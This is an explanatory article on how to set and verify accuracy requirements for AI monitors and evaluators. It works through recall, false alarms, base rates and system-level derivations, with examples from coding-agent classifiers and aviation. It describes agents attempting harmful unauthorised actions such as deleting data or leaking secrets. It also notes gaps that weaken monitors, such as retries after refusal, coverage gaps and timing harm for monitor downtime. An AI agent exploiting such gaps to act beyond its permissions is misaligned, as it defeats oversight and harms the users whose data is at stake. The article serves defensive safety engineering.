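# Accuracy and reliability requirements for AI evaluators and monitors inside larger systems

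## What does it mean to require a certain accuracy of an AI evaluator or monitor?

Many AI systems include automated components that judge requests, outputs or actions. An *evaluator* scores or grades outputs for measurement, selection or training. For example, a grading program may score answers so that developers can compare two models or train a new one. A *monitor* watches a running system and raises an alarm or blocks an action. It may be a classifier that blocks or allows each request, or a second language model that checks what an agent (a model that acts through software tools) is about to do. Both evaluators and monitors make mistakes, and whoever builds one into a larger system has to decide how many mistakes the system can tolerate.

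Suppose a team runs one million agent tasks a year, 100 of which contain a harmful unauthorised action, and a supplier tells the team that its monitor is "95% accurate". The team can't tell from that figure whether the monitor is good enough. A monitor that wrongly flags about 5% of the harmless tasks is about 95% accurate whether it catches all 100 harmful tasks or none of them. A monitor that never flags anything would be more accurate still, at 99.99%.

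The same problem occurs outside the thought experiment. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) starts with a skin cancer app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%, and points out that a program that always answers "no melanoma" would score about as well across the general population.

### Four jobs, four prices for the same mistake

What an error costs depends on what the verdict sets off, and evaluators and monitors do roughly four jobs.

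Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks a coding agent's riskier actions before they run and can block them. If it misses a dangerous action, the action runs. If it blocks a harmless one, the agent gets a refusal with a reason and usually finds another way. The software stops and calls the user only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. False blocks therefore do little harm here, but they would do more if each one ended the session. Anthropic measured a miss rate of 17% on real dangerous actions and judged it against how users had worked before. It is a large improvement for users who had switched all checks off, and arguably a step back for users who had read every request carefully.

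A monitor can also raise alarms for a human reviewer, who spends time on false alarms but can correct them. Misses go uncorrected because nobody sees them. OpenAI runs a monitor of this kind over its internal coding agents and, as SecurityBrief New Zealand reported, cannot yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses on open-ended real traffic. The monitor also needs to show the reviewer where the error is, which is a separate skill from detecting one. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tested language models as monitors of reasoning traces. Giving the monitors certified answers raised their balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of bad and good traces judged correctly) from 0.637 to 0.796, but the share of errors they located exactly rose only from 0.261 to 0.379.

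By contrast, no single verdict matters much when an evaluator measures or chooses among outputs. Developers use thousands of verdicts to estimate how often each of two models breaks a rule. Errors shrink the measured gap between the models if they affect both equally, and can reverse it if they favour one.

The fourth job is to supply training rewards. If a grader wrongly passes some kind of bad answer, training makes the model give that kind of answer more often, so the grader has to judge more of the cases it gets wrong. A 5% error rate before training may therefore not hold afterwards.

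### The two errors and the measures built on them

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give real counts for two judges, that is, classifiers that label model responses as violating a policy or not. Each judge saw 1,000 responses, of which 83 were violations. Judge A's verdicts came out like this:

| | Judge A flags it | Judge A passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 63 | 20 (misses) | 83 |
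| Harmless | 133 (false alarms) | 784 | 917 |

An evaluator or monitor can make two kinds of error, misses and false alarms, and every common measure of accuracy is a ratio of cells in this table. The last column below is for a judge that never flags anything.

| Measure | Calculation for Judge A | Judge A | Judge B | Never flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share of all cases that are bad | 83 / 1,000 | 8.3% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
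| Recall: share of bad cases flagged | 63 / 83 | 75.9% | 56.6% | 0% |
| False-positive rate: share of harmless cases flagged | 133 / 917 | 14.5% | 7.5% | 0% |
| Precision: share of flagged cases that are bad | 63 / 196 | 32.1% | 40.5% | none flagged |
| Youden's index (J): recall minus false-positive rate | 0.759 − 0.145 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Accuracy: share of all verdicts that are right | 847 / 1,000 | 84.7% | 89.5% | 91.7% |

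Accuracy ranks the three in exactly the wrong order, if the point is to tell violations from harmless responses. The reason is visible in the formula:

$$\text{accuracy} = b \cdot \text{recall} + (1-b)(1-\text{false-positive rate})$$

where $b$ is the base rate. With 83 bad cases and 917 harmless ones, the harmless cases carry eleven times the weight. On the agent fleet they carry 9,999 times the weight, so raising recall from zero to 100% moves accuracy by one hundredth of a percentage point. The supplier's "95% accurate" is, for practical purposes, a false-positive rate of 5% and no information about recall.

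Youden's index avoids this because neither of its two ingredients depends on the base rate. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the verdict carries no information. It also has a direct meaning for the measuring job. If a model truly breaks the policy in a share $x$ of its responses, the judge will report

$$y = \text{recall} \cdot x + \text{false-positive rate} \cdot (1-x)$$

and two models that truly differ by $\Delta x$ will appear to differ by $J \cdot \Delta x$. A real gap of 10 percentage points looks like 6.1 points to Judge A and 4.9 to Judge B. Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by J, or by balanced accuracy, which is the same thing on another scale: $(J+1)/2$.

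That recommendation does not carry over to the other jobs. J gives equal weight to a percentage point of recall and a percentage point of false positives, but on the fleet a point of recall is one harmful task a year and a point of false positives is about 10,000 harmless ones. A team that has to review every flag by hand could reasonably prefer Judge B. Recall alone is not a sufficient measure either. One monitor in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* flagged 94.5% of everything it read. Its recall of 0.972 would have put it first in a ranking by recall, but it also flagged about 92% of the good traces, for a J of 0.05.

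A requirement has to state the miss rate and the false-block rate together, because designers can usually lower one by raising the other. Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. The first, which is instructed to err towards blocking, missed 6.6% of the real dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. A second, slower stage rechecks whatever the first one flags. With both stages, the misses rose to 17% and the false blocks fell to 0.4%. Each such pair of rates, fixed by a choice of decision threshold, is an *operating point*. Quoting the first stage's 6.6% alongside the full system's 0.4% would misdescribe the classifier, because neither operating point achieves both.

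### Accuracy, reliability and coverage

Accuracy is how often single verdicts are right, while reliability is whether the component stays that accurate over time, over repeated runs and under changed conditions, and whether it is running when someone needs it. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) breaks this down into questions that an engineer can test separately: whether the same input gets the same response each time (variability), whether a small change to the input changes the output a lot (stability), and whether performance declines gradually at the edge of the conditions the designers planned for (robustness).

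Random variation in a blocker's decisions can make it less protective than its accuracy suggests, because an agent can retry after a refusal. If a blocker misses any given harmful action 5% of the time, purely at random, the action gets through within three attempts 14% of the time ($1 - 0.95^3$). If a blocker with the same accuracy always missed the same 5% of actions and caught the rest, retrying would gain the agent nothing. A cap on consecutive refusals, such as Anthropic's, partly limits the risk from retries.

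More capable models may not be more reliable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only a little, and consistency often got worse as models grew larger. Those results are for agents doing tasks, and whether they hold for monitors is an open question, but nobody should assume that a more capable monitor is more reliable without testing it.

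Coverage is the share of activity that the component sees. A monitor with 95% recall that sees 80% of the fleet's tasks catches 76% of the harmful ones, provided that harm is equally common in the tasks it does not see. Some of the gap is usually deliberate. Anthropic lets file reads and edits inside the project folder skip the classifier, because reads change nothing and version control makes edits easy to review. Users create other gaps. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written standing permissions for shell commands by June 2026. Auto mode has to set aside the broadest of these, because otherwise the commands that could do the most damage would never reach the classifier. Full coverage seems to be rare across machine-learning systems. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) reviews 94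 sources, none of which covers all five layers of a production system, from data preparation to the application, and only eight of which cover four.

### Failures per demand and failures over time

Even when the required recall is specified, "how often does it fail?" can refer to two kinds of measure that are not interchangeable. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) takes the distinction from traditional software reliability. Engineers judge systems that act only when called upon, such as an emergency shutdown, by the probability of failure per demand. For systems that run continuously, the natural measure is the rate of failures per hour or per mile, or the probability of getting through a stated period without a failure.

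A monitor needs both a per-demand requirement for its miss rate and a time-based requirement for its downtime. Each harmful task counts as one demand. At a 5% miss rate, the monitor misses five of the fleet's 100 harmful tasks a year. If the fleet doubles in size, the miss rate stays at 5% but the number of misses doubles to ten. If the monitor is also off for 1% of the year, about 88 hours, one more harmful task a year goes unchecked on average, and more than one if someone deliberately times harmful tasks for when it is off.

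Per-demand figures also depend on the choice of unit. Anthropic's 0.4% is a rate per tool call. If a task involves 50 checked calls and the errors are independent, about 18% of harmless tasks will run into at least one false block, which is about 45 times what a reader would expect if they took 0.4% as the rate per task.

### The parts of a complete requirement

Zhao gives a hypothetical example of a customer-support model. The operator accepts a named version of the service only if the probability of a failure of severity 3 or higher is below 2.5% for one billing-dispute conversation with a customer from a specified population. To pass, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on that probability must be below 2.5%. If testing yields an estimate of 1.8% with an upper bound of 2.9%, the service does not pass. It may well meet the requirement, but there is not enough evidence to show this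 at the required confidence level.

Six things are needed for a requirement of this sort, and leaving any of them out changes what the number means.

An accuracy requirement must first define what counts as an error. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* shows why this matters with a simple rule that flags a reasoning trace whenever its final answer is wrong. The rule reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.888 but catches none of the critical cases, where the answer is right and the reasoning is wrong. The requirement must also specify whether errors are counted per action, task, conversation or hour.

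When people state an accuracy requirement, the part they most often leave out is probably the population of cases it applies to. Anthropic has published four miss rates across successive versions of its auto-mode classifier: 17% on 52 real overeager actions, 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, 11% on dangerous commands slipped into a study with 1,053 paid testers (who missed 86%), and 7% on synthetic attacks built with the firm Apollo Research. Anthropic warns that the 7% is not the rate on real traffic. Some of the spread reflects changes to the classifier, but the 17% is about three times the 5.7% even though both come from the same evaluation of the same pipeline.

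The requirement also specifies how confidently the team must show that the monitor meets the required level. The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. Finally, the requirement specifies what happens when the monitor fails to answer and when it fails its test.

Here is "the monitor must be 95% accurate" rewritten for the fleet:

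> On tasks drawn at random from the fleet's live traffic, the current version of the monitor must stop at least 95% of tasks containing a harmful unauthorised action before the action takes effect. Harmful tasks that never reach the monitor count as misses. The monitor must stop no more than 0.5% of harmless tasks. One-sided 95% confidence bounds on both rates must meet these limits. If the monitor gives no verdict within ten seconds, the task waits for a person. The team repeats the test every six months and after any change to the monitor, the agents or their tools. If the monitor fails, the agents lose write access until it passes.

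A tester could check this, but the 95% and the 0.5% are still placeholders. Nothing so far justifies them over 80% or 99.9%.

### Where the level should come from

People commonly set accuracy requirements from the bottom up, by running the available components on a benchmark and treating the best score as the standard. That score shows what accuracy is achievable, but not whether it is enough for the system. Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, found signs of this habit when they asked 22 practitioners which properties they test, or ought to test, in machine-learning models. Accuracy and related measures came up far more often than anything else, partly because the people who build a model often never receive the requirements of the system it will go into.

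The top-down method starts with what the whole system must achieve and works back to what the component must achieve. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues show that the requirement can change with how the same model is used. In their example, a melanoma detector that replaces dermatologists' yearly check-ups would have to outperform dermatologists, while one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner might not need to perform as well. Zhao asks for requirements on a language model inside a larger system to be justified in the same way, taking into account the other safeguards, the chances of recovering from errors and how the components depend on each other.

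Sometimes no available component can meet the derived number. In that case, Lewis and colleagues would send the test results back to the system's designers. The designers can then narrow the agents' permissions, add a second check or accept a looser target. They can also lower the component's requirement and change nothing else, but then the system no longer meets the limit from which the requirement was derived.

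## How is a component's requirement derived from a limit on the whole system?

Getting from a system target to a component's requirement takes four steps:

1. Set the end-to-end target: what counts as a failure, and how many failures the system may have in a stated period.
2. Trace the paths to failure. For each path, list everything that has to go wrong before harm occurs, including every safeguard that has to fail.
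3. Write the residual failure rate (the failures left after all the safeguards have acted) as a formula with a term for each item on the path.
4. Put in values for everything except the component, and solve for the component.

Safety engineers in older industries already work in roughly this order. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), engineers doing a functional safety assessment identify the hazards, estimate how likely and how serious they are, choose mitigations, and then write the safety requirements.

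A team that skips the second step will often demand too much accuracy. Kaakai and Raffi (2023) point out in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* that machine-learning models rarely exceed 99% accuracy, or about one wrong output in 100. In their industrial experience, a single wrong output seldom causes an accident, because designers have removed single points of failure (parts whose failure alone could cause an accident). They worry more about a model that keeps failing long enough for something else to fail too.

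### The agent fleet

Of the fleet's one million tasks a year, 100 contain a harmful unauthorised action, such as deleting a customer's data. Suppose the operator will accept at most five incidents a year on average, where an incident is a harmful action that nothing stops.

For an incident to happen, an agent has to attempt something harmful and the other safeguards, such as limits on its permissions, have to let it through. Then either the monitor misses it, or the monitor raises an alarm and the interruption comes too late. The expected number of incidents is therefore

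$$R = N \times \pi \times (1-s) \times (1-\rho r)$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks, $\pi$ is the base rate, $s$ is the share of harmful tasks that the other safeguards stop, $\rho$ is the monitor's recall, and $r$ is the chance that an alarm on a harmful task leads to an interruption in time. If the other safeguards stop half of the harmful tasks ($s = 0.5$), the target becomes

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0001 \times 0.5 \times (1-\rho r) \le 5$$

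so $50(1-\rho r) \le 5$, and $\rho r$ must be at least 0.90. If 95% of alarms lead to an interruption in time ($r = 0.95$), recall must be at least 0.90 / 0.95, or 0.947.

At that recall, the monitor misses about 2.6 of the 50 harmful tasks that reach it. It flags the other 47.4, and about 2.4 of those go ahead anyway because the interruption comes too late. Nearly half of the remaining incidents are thus ones that the monitor caught. For a general limit $L$, the requirement is

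$$\rho \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(1-\frac{L}{N\pi(1-s)}\right)$$

If the right-hand side exceeds 1, no monitor can meet the target and the operator must change something else. On the fleet, this happens when $r$ is below 0.90. Gaps in coverage have the same effect, because $\rho$ has to count every harmful task that gets past the other safeguards, including those the monitor never sees. A monitor that sees only 80% of these tasks would leave at least 12 incidents a year, even if it caught every one it saw.

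The placeholder requirement for the fleet was to stop 95% of all harmful tasks before they take effect. The derivation replaces it with a requirement to stop 90% of the harmful tasks that get past the other safeguards, which means the monitor itself needs 94.7% recall. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a way to set the monitor's alarm threshold from such a requirement. The developer fixes the permitted probability that the monitor never raises an alarm on an unsafe sequence, then picks the most permissive threshold that stays within that limit. Lowering the permitted miss rate produces more false alarms, and whether the system can handle them must be calculated separately.

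The required recall depends on whether the target limits the average number of incidents per year or the number in any single year. $R$ is an average, and if incidents occur independently, a fleet that averages five a year will have six or more in about 38% of years. An operator who wants no more than five in 19 years out of 20 needs an average of about 2.6, which raises the required recall from 0.947 to 0.998.

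### What the formula assumes

Multiplying the shares together is correct only if they are independent, and on the fleet they probably aren't. The other safeguards are likely to stop the more blatant half of the harmful tasks, which are also the easiest for the monitor to catch. Suppose the monitor has a recall of 0.947 when tested on all 100 harmful tasks, and catches all 50 that the other safeguards would have stopped anyway. Its recall on the remaining 50 is then about 0.895, and $R$ is 7.5, which is 50% over the system's target even though the monitor met its specification.

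The simplest remedy is to define $\rho$ as recall on the tasks that get past the other safeguards, and to measure it on those tasks. Designers can also try to make failures less correlated. Kaakai and Raffi list the design principle that a monitor should share no dangerous failure mode with the function it monitors. In a set of templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) give the example of two object detectors, each with a recall of 0.85. To claim that both miss the same vehicle only 2% of the time, a developer needs test results showing that their failures are independent.

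*CENTRY* (2026), a model for estimating AI risk over time, bounds the total risk by the sum of three component risks plus a term for interactions between them. It warns that complex systems may require estimating that term rather than assuming it is small. If the fleet's operator set aside one of the five incidents allowed each year for interactions, the remaining four would require a recall of 0.968.

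The formula also uses one value of $r$ for every alarm. A slow leak of files leaves time for someone to step in, but a deletion may be over in a second. If the monitor is best at spotting fast actions, the true number of incidents will be higher than the formula predicts. Many false alarms can also lower $r$ if people have to act on the alarms.

The formula also assumes that adding the monitor changes nothing else in the system. If the operator loosens permissions because a monitor is in place, $s$ falls. At $s = 0.4$, 60 harmful tasks reach the monitor and the expected number of incidents rises to six, even though the monitor itself has not changed. The formula treats all incidents as equally bad and assumes one attempt per harmful task, although an agent that can retry after a refusal gets several. It also assumes that the monitor causes no harm itself.

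Finally, every value holds only for the conditions in which someone measured it. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes that a runtime monitor watch for departures from those conditions and switch the system to a fallback when they occur. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, in *An Assurance Case Pattern to Argue Quantitative Safety Targets for AI Components*, put the departures into the formula itself. In simplified notation, they bound the probability $P$ of a safety-related failure without a warning by

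$$P \le f(1-o-d) + o(1-d_o) + w(1-o)$$

Here $f$ is the failure rate found in testing, $o$ is the probability that the component operates outside its intended scope, $d$ and $d_o$ are the probabilities of detecting a failure and an out-of-scope situation at runtime, and $w$ is the probability that a test label is wrong.

The first term has the same form as the fleet's formula, a failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that go undetected. The other two terms, which cover out-of-scope use and wrong labels, are easy to forget. In an example from Kläs and colleagues, the probability that a vehicle's recognition system gives information that could lead the vehicle through a stop sign must be below 0.002. With invented values of $f = 0.005$, $o = 0.01$, $d = 0.8$, $d_o = 0.95$ and $w = 0.0005$, the total is just under 0.002 and meets the target, but half of it comes from out-of-scope use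 and wrong labels. A team that looked only at the first term would put the probability at about half the limit.

### The same calculation in functional safety

Engineers who follow IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for automatic protection systems, do a similar calculation with ratios. They estimate the risk without the protective function and divide it by the tolerable risk. The result is the *risk reduction factor* that the function has to supply. Its reciprocal is the permitted *probability of failure on demand*. The standard groups these figures into four *safety integrity levels*:

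| Safety integrity level | Probability of dangerous failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour, for continuous operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

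The fleet has to cut its incidents from 100 a year to five, a factor of 20. The other safeguards supply a factor of 2, which leaves a factor of 10 for the monitor and the interruption together. Their combined probability of failure on demand can therefore be no higher than 0.1, which is at the weakest end of level 1. To reach level 2, they would have to stop more than 99% of the harmful tasks that reach them. The 0.1 limit applies to the whole chain from detection to interruption, so a supplier who quotes a level for the monitor's model alone has left out $r$.

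This comparison makes the fleet look better than it should, though, because the on-demand figures apply to functions used at most about once a year, and the fleet's monitor faces 50 harmful tasks a year. By the hourly measure, five misses a year is about $6 \times 10^{-4}$ an hour, more than 50 times the limit for level 1. The standard's arithmetic is easier to apply to an AI monitor than its levels are, because earning a level requires meeting requirements for the development process as well as the failure rate.

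### Pai's derivation for an aircraft braking system

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) applies the method to a learned component, deriving the recall required of a neural network from an aviation safety target. The example is an emergency braking system for aircraft on the ground. A camera films the taxiway, a neural network detects No Entry signs in the images, and the system alerts the crew when the aircraft approaches a restricted area. The analysis does not cover automatic braking.

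Aviation engineers call the limit on the whole system a *quantitative safety objective*. It caps the average probability of an event with adverse safety effects, and depends on how severe those effects are. The pilot is still the main safeguard here, so a missing alert counts as a minor failure, with a limit of $10^{-3}$ per flight hour. A fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure down to the events that could combine to cause it, gives the sign-detection part a limit of $4 \times 10^{-4}$ per flight. Halving this, mainly because an average flight encounters two such signs, gives an effective limit of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ per taxi operation.

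That limit concerns missed signs, whereas developers test a network on images. Pai connects the two with a simple abstraction of what the component does. As the aircraft approaches a sign, the network processes 12 images. The number 12 follows from the taxiing speed, the braking distance, the pilot's reaction time and how often the network delivers a result. The component confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of the 12, in any order, so it fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If each image is an independent trial with miss probability $p$, the probability of failure is

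$$\Pr(\text{sign not confirmed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i} p^i (1-p)^{12-i}$$

This equals $2 \times 10^{-4}$ when $p$ is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 0.1, where the formula gives a failure probability of about $5 \times 10^{-5}$. A network that misses one image in ten can therefore, on paper, support a component that misses one sign in 20,000. The full set of targets runs from the component down to the test data:

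| Part | Target |
|---|---|
| Whole learned component | Fails to confirm a sign in fewer than 2 in 10,000 taxi operations |
| Confirmation rule | Confirms a sign when at least 6 of 12 images show it |
| Sign detector | Misses the sign in at most 10% of images that contain it; tolerable miss ratio of 18.7% within a run of 12 |
| Neural network | Generalisation error (error rate on new inputs from the intended conditions) of at most 0.124; recall in testing of at least 0.9 |
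| Data | About 26,400 independent samples |

Pai calculates the sample size from the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, using a general statistical bound called Hoeffding's inequality. The calculation allows at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that the measured error differs from the true error by more than half of that gap. Pai notes that the bound is pessimistic and that other methods might need fewer samples.

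The component's requirement also depends on the choice of probability model. An earlier analysis of the same system used a different distribution and gave a permitted miss rate of 0.19 per image, with five hits needed for confirmation. Under Pai's formula, a system with those values would miss about four signs in 10,000, twice the limit.

Pai's derivation assumes a working camera, uncorrupted data and no objects that look like a No Entry sign. It leaves out false positives and false classifications, and Pai acknowledges that this makes the requirements "more optimistic than they should be". It also doesn't cover robustness to disturbed images, and Pai leaves full validation of the method for later work. The most serious limit is the assumption that misses in different frames are independent. Successive video frames of one sign look much alike, so a network that misses the sign in one frame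 is likely to miss it in the next.

Pai's answer is that developers should use the independent-trials model only to *set* the requirements. To *verify* them, developers must test the finished component on realistic, correlated images against the whole list, including the limit per taxi operation. That seems right, but it means the recall figure isn't sufficient by itself. In the extreme case, a network with 90% recall detects the same nine signs out of ten in every frame and always misses the tenth. It meets the recall target exactly but misses 10% of signs, 500 times the limit.

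Bloomfield and colleagues found the same mismatch between the figures needed for safety arguments and those reported from machine-learning tests. One test of a traffic-light detector gives a recall of 0.87, which doesn't show how often a car would fail to stop. In another, a system detected every red light in the test data within 1.6 seconds, from at least 80 metres away. That result is much closer to what a safety argument requires, because a car has to detect the light in time but not in every frame. Similarly, the operator of a monitor that checks an agent's task at several steps needs to know its miss rate for the whole task.

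### Measuring a monitor by its effect on the system

The fleet's formula counts incidents, but a system can also fail by degrees, and a monitor can cost more than it saves. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three measures that allow for both. Each situation gets a safety score $S$ and a mission score $M$, which add up what happens afterwards as a result of the model's output and the monitor's response. Averaged over all the situations the system is meant to handle,

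$$\text{safety gain} = S_{\text{with monitor}} - S_{\text{without}}$$
$$\text{residual hazard} = S_{\text{perfect model}} - S_{\text{with monitor}}$$
$$\text{availability cost} = M_{\text{without}} - M_{\text{with monitor}}$$

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system. If each task on the fleet scores 1 when it ends without an incident and 0 otherwise, the monitor's safety gain is 45 per million tasks and its residual hazard is 5 per million. If the monitor also blocks 0.5% of harmless tasks, and a blocked task counts as entirely lost, its availability cost is about 5,000 per million. The end-to-end target limits residual hazard, but a usable requirement must also limit availability cost.

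The safety gain can be negative. Stopping an agent halfway through a database migration might do more damage than letting it finish, and a count of misses and false alarms wouldn't show this. Measuring the safety gain requires someone to decide how to score the outcomes. Guerin and colleagues argue that people who run ordinary evaluations make such decisions too, without stating them. The usual way of testing classifiers, for example, treats every misclassification as equally dangerous. They also warn that the results hold only for the model and operating conditions tested, so an operator can't assume that a monitor will provide the same safety gain in another system.

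*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applied the measures to a vision system for landing aircraft. Without monitors, the residual hazard was 0.202, so about 20% of images led to errors. All the monitors together correctly rejected about half of the sources of error but reduced availability by about 0.3. If the landing system had needed a residual hazard of 0.05, these monitors would not have been enough, even with that loss of availability.

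Scores of this kind are hard to obtain from a labelled test set alone. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) cites an experiment in which simulating the running system revealed several safety violations that offline tests had missed, and recommends evaluating monitors inside the system they belong to.

### Where the top number comes from

The discussion so far assumes a limit of five incidents a year. Kläs and colleagues describe several *risk acceptance criteria*, or rules for deciding how much risk is tolerable, that a developer could use to set such a limit.

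One way to set the limit is to compare the new system with what already exists. If a similar technical system is in use, the new one should be at least as safe overall. AI often does work that no earlier machine did, and it must then be compared with people doing the same job. Automated cars, for instance, should cause fewer crashes on average than human drivers. If staff doing the fleet's million tasks by hand would cause 12 comparable incidents a year, the limit under this criterion is 12.

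Under a stricter criterion, a technical system must not add significantly to background mortality, the risk of death that people face anyway. The permitted failure rates are therefore very low. This criterion suits vehicles and machinery better than the fleet, where most of the harm would be lost data or money.

The third criterion is that risk should be *as low as reasonably practicable*. Developers keep adding safety measures for as long as the reduction in risk justifies the cost. The standard becomes stricter as technology improves, but by itself it sets no upper limit on risk. A recogniser that misreads one stop sign in 200 might be the best that anyone can reasonably build and still be too unreliable for a self-driving car. Kläs and colleagues therefore want a developer to argue separately that the component meets a fixed numerical target and that its risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

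All of these criteria still require judgement, because someone has to choose the comparison, decide what counts as an incident and say how much cost is reasonable. A critic could fairly object that the derivation turns a value judgement into "0.947", which looks like a measurement. If somebody chose the five by judgement, no evidence supports the third decimal place.

The reply is that a team which skips the derivation makes the same judgement without seeing it. On the fleet, with the other values fixed, each limit corresponds to a recall:

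| Limit on incidents a year | Share of harmful tasks reaching the monitor that must be flagged and stopped | Required recall |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.947 |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.98 | Impossible |

Anyone who approves a monitor with 80% recall is accepting 12 incidents a year, even if they never state the number. Writing it down lets the people who would suffer the incidents dispute it. The last row shows that meeting a limit of one incident a year requires faster interruption or stronger safeguards, because a better monitor would not achieve it. The National Academies similarly describe a component's accuracy target as a trade-off between the cost of collecting more data, the resulting error rate, and the cost of handling errors elsewhere in the design.

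This addresses the charge of false objectivity, but not the question of who chooses the limit. In Pai's example, regulators had already tied the limit to the severity of the failure, so the developer could not pick a convenient one. The fleet's operator has no such constraint. It could test the monitor it already owns, find a recall of 80%, and then choose a limit of 12 incidents a year to match. Fixing the limit before anyone tests a monitor makes that harder.

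## How many false alarms can the system bear?

A monitor that stops every task meets any recall requirement, so the system also needs a limit on false alarms. Suppose the fleet's reviewers can handle 20 alarms a day, or 7,300 a year. As many as 100 of those could be true alarms, which would leave 7,200 for false ones. The fleet runs 999,900 harmless tasks a year, so the false-positive rate has to stay below 7,200 / 999,900, or about 0.72% per task.

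That ceiling keeps alarms within the reviewers' capacity only on average over a year. If alarms arrive independently, a monitor that averages 20 a day will raise more than 20 on about 44% of days. The excess may not matter if reviewers can catch up on quiet days, but the delay matters if an agent keeps working while its alarm waits for review. An operator who wants at most 20 alarms on 95% of days needs an average of about 14 a day, which lowers the ceiling to about 0.5%. This happens to be the figure in the fleet's placeholder requirement.

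### Precision when harm is rare

Even at the ceiling, almost every alarm is false. A monitor with the required recall of 0.947 flags about 95 of the 100 harmful tasks, so its precision across 7,300 alarms is 1.3%. Reviewers would see a real case about once every four days. This count is favourable because it includes harmful tasks that the other safeguards would have stopped anyway. If only the 50 that get past those safeguards reach the monitor, precision is about 0.65%.

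With $\pi$ for the base rate, $\rho$ for recall and $\phi$ for the false-positive rate,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\rho}{\pi\rho + (1-\pi)\phi}$$

When harm is this rare, precision is roughly $\pi\rho/\phi$. Perfect recall would raise the fleet's precision only from 1.3% to 1.4%, while halving the false-positive rate would almost double it. For half the alarms to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or 95 false alarms a year.

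A published precision therefore means little without its base rate. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, tested monitors on simulated runs of coding agents, some of which went wrong at a known step, for instance by leaking secrets or deleting a database. A judge built on the model GPT-4.1-mini had a recall of 95.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.6%. For a setting where 8.1% of runs are bad, this works out to a precision of about 0.60. At the fleet's base rate of 1 in 10,000, the same judge has a precision of 0.17%:

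$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.954}{0.0001 \times 0.954 + 0.9999 \times 0.056} \approx 0.0017$$

The table applies the rates of three StepShield monitors to the fleet.

| Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate | Alarms a day on the fleet | Precision on the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet's requirement | at least 94.7% | at most 0.73% | 20 | 1.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 154 | 0.17% |
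| o4-mini judge | 88% | 0.9% | 25 | 1.0% |
| 847 text-matching rules | 86.1% | 77.8% | 2,132 | 0.01% |

These false-positive rates are uncertain. The test had only 108 harmless runs, so 5.6% is six false alarms and 0.9% is one. The o4-mini judge's true rate could plausibly be between 0.2% and 5%. On a larger set of runs, the GPT-4.1-mini judge flagged 36.4% of the harmless ones, and its recall dropped to about 62%. Felicia and colleagues consider the harmless runs in that set artificially hard for the judge and trust the smaller set more. They may be right, but live traffic could resemble either set, and at 36.4% the fleet's reviewers would get about 1,000 alarms a day.

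StepShield also measures when each alarm comes, and some alarms on bad runs come so early that they are effectively false. The text-matching rules flagged 86% of the bad runs, but on average five steps before anything bad happened. A reviewer who opened such an alarm would find only harmless steps and might well let the task continue. The GPT-4.1-mini judge did much better, and 89% of its detections came at the first bad step or within three steps after it. Multiplying that by its recall gives 85% of all bad runs detected in that window. The fleet needs to flag and stop 90% in time, so if it can wait at most three steps, this judge is too slow and also raises too many false alarms.

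### Many checks in one task

The 0.73% ceiling applies to a whole task, but many monitors check each step. If a task involves 50 checks and false alarms are independent, the rate $a$ for each check must satisfy

$$1-(1-a)^{50} \le 0.0073$$

which gives a limit of about 0.015%, or one false alarm in 6,800 checks. At the 0.4% per call of Anthropic's coding classifier, the fleet's reviewers would get about 500 false alarms a day. Anthropic can live with that rate because its refusals normally go back to the agent.

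Task length matters for the same reason. StepShield's runs average about 13 steps. If the judge's false alarms are independent from step to step, a false alarm rate of 5.6% per run means about 0.45% per step, and the judge would flag 20% of harmless 50-step tasks.

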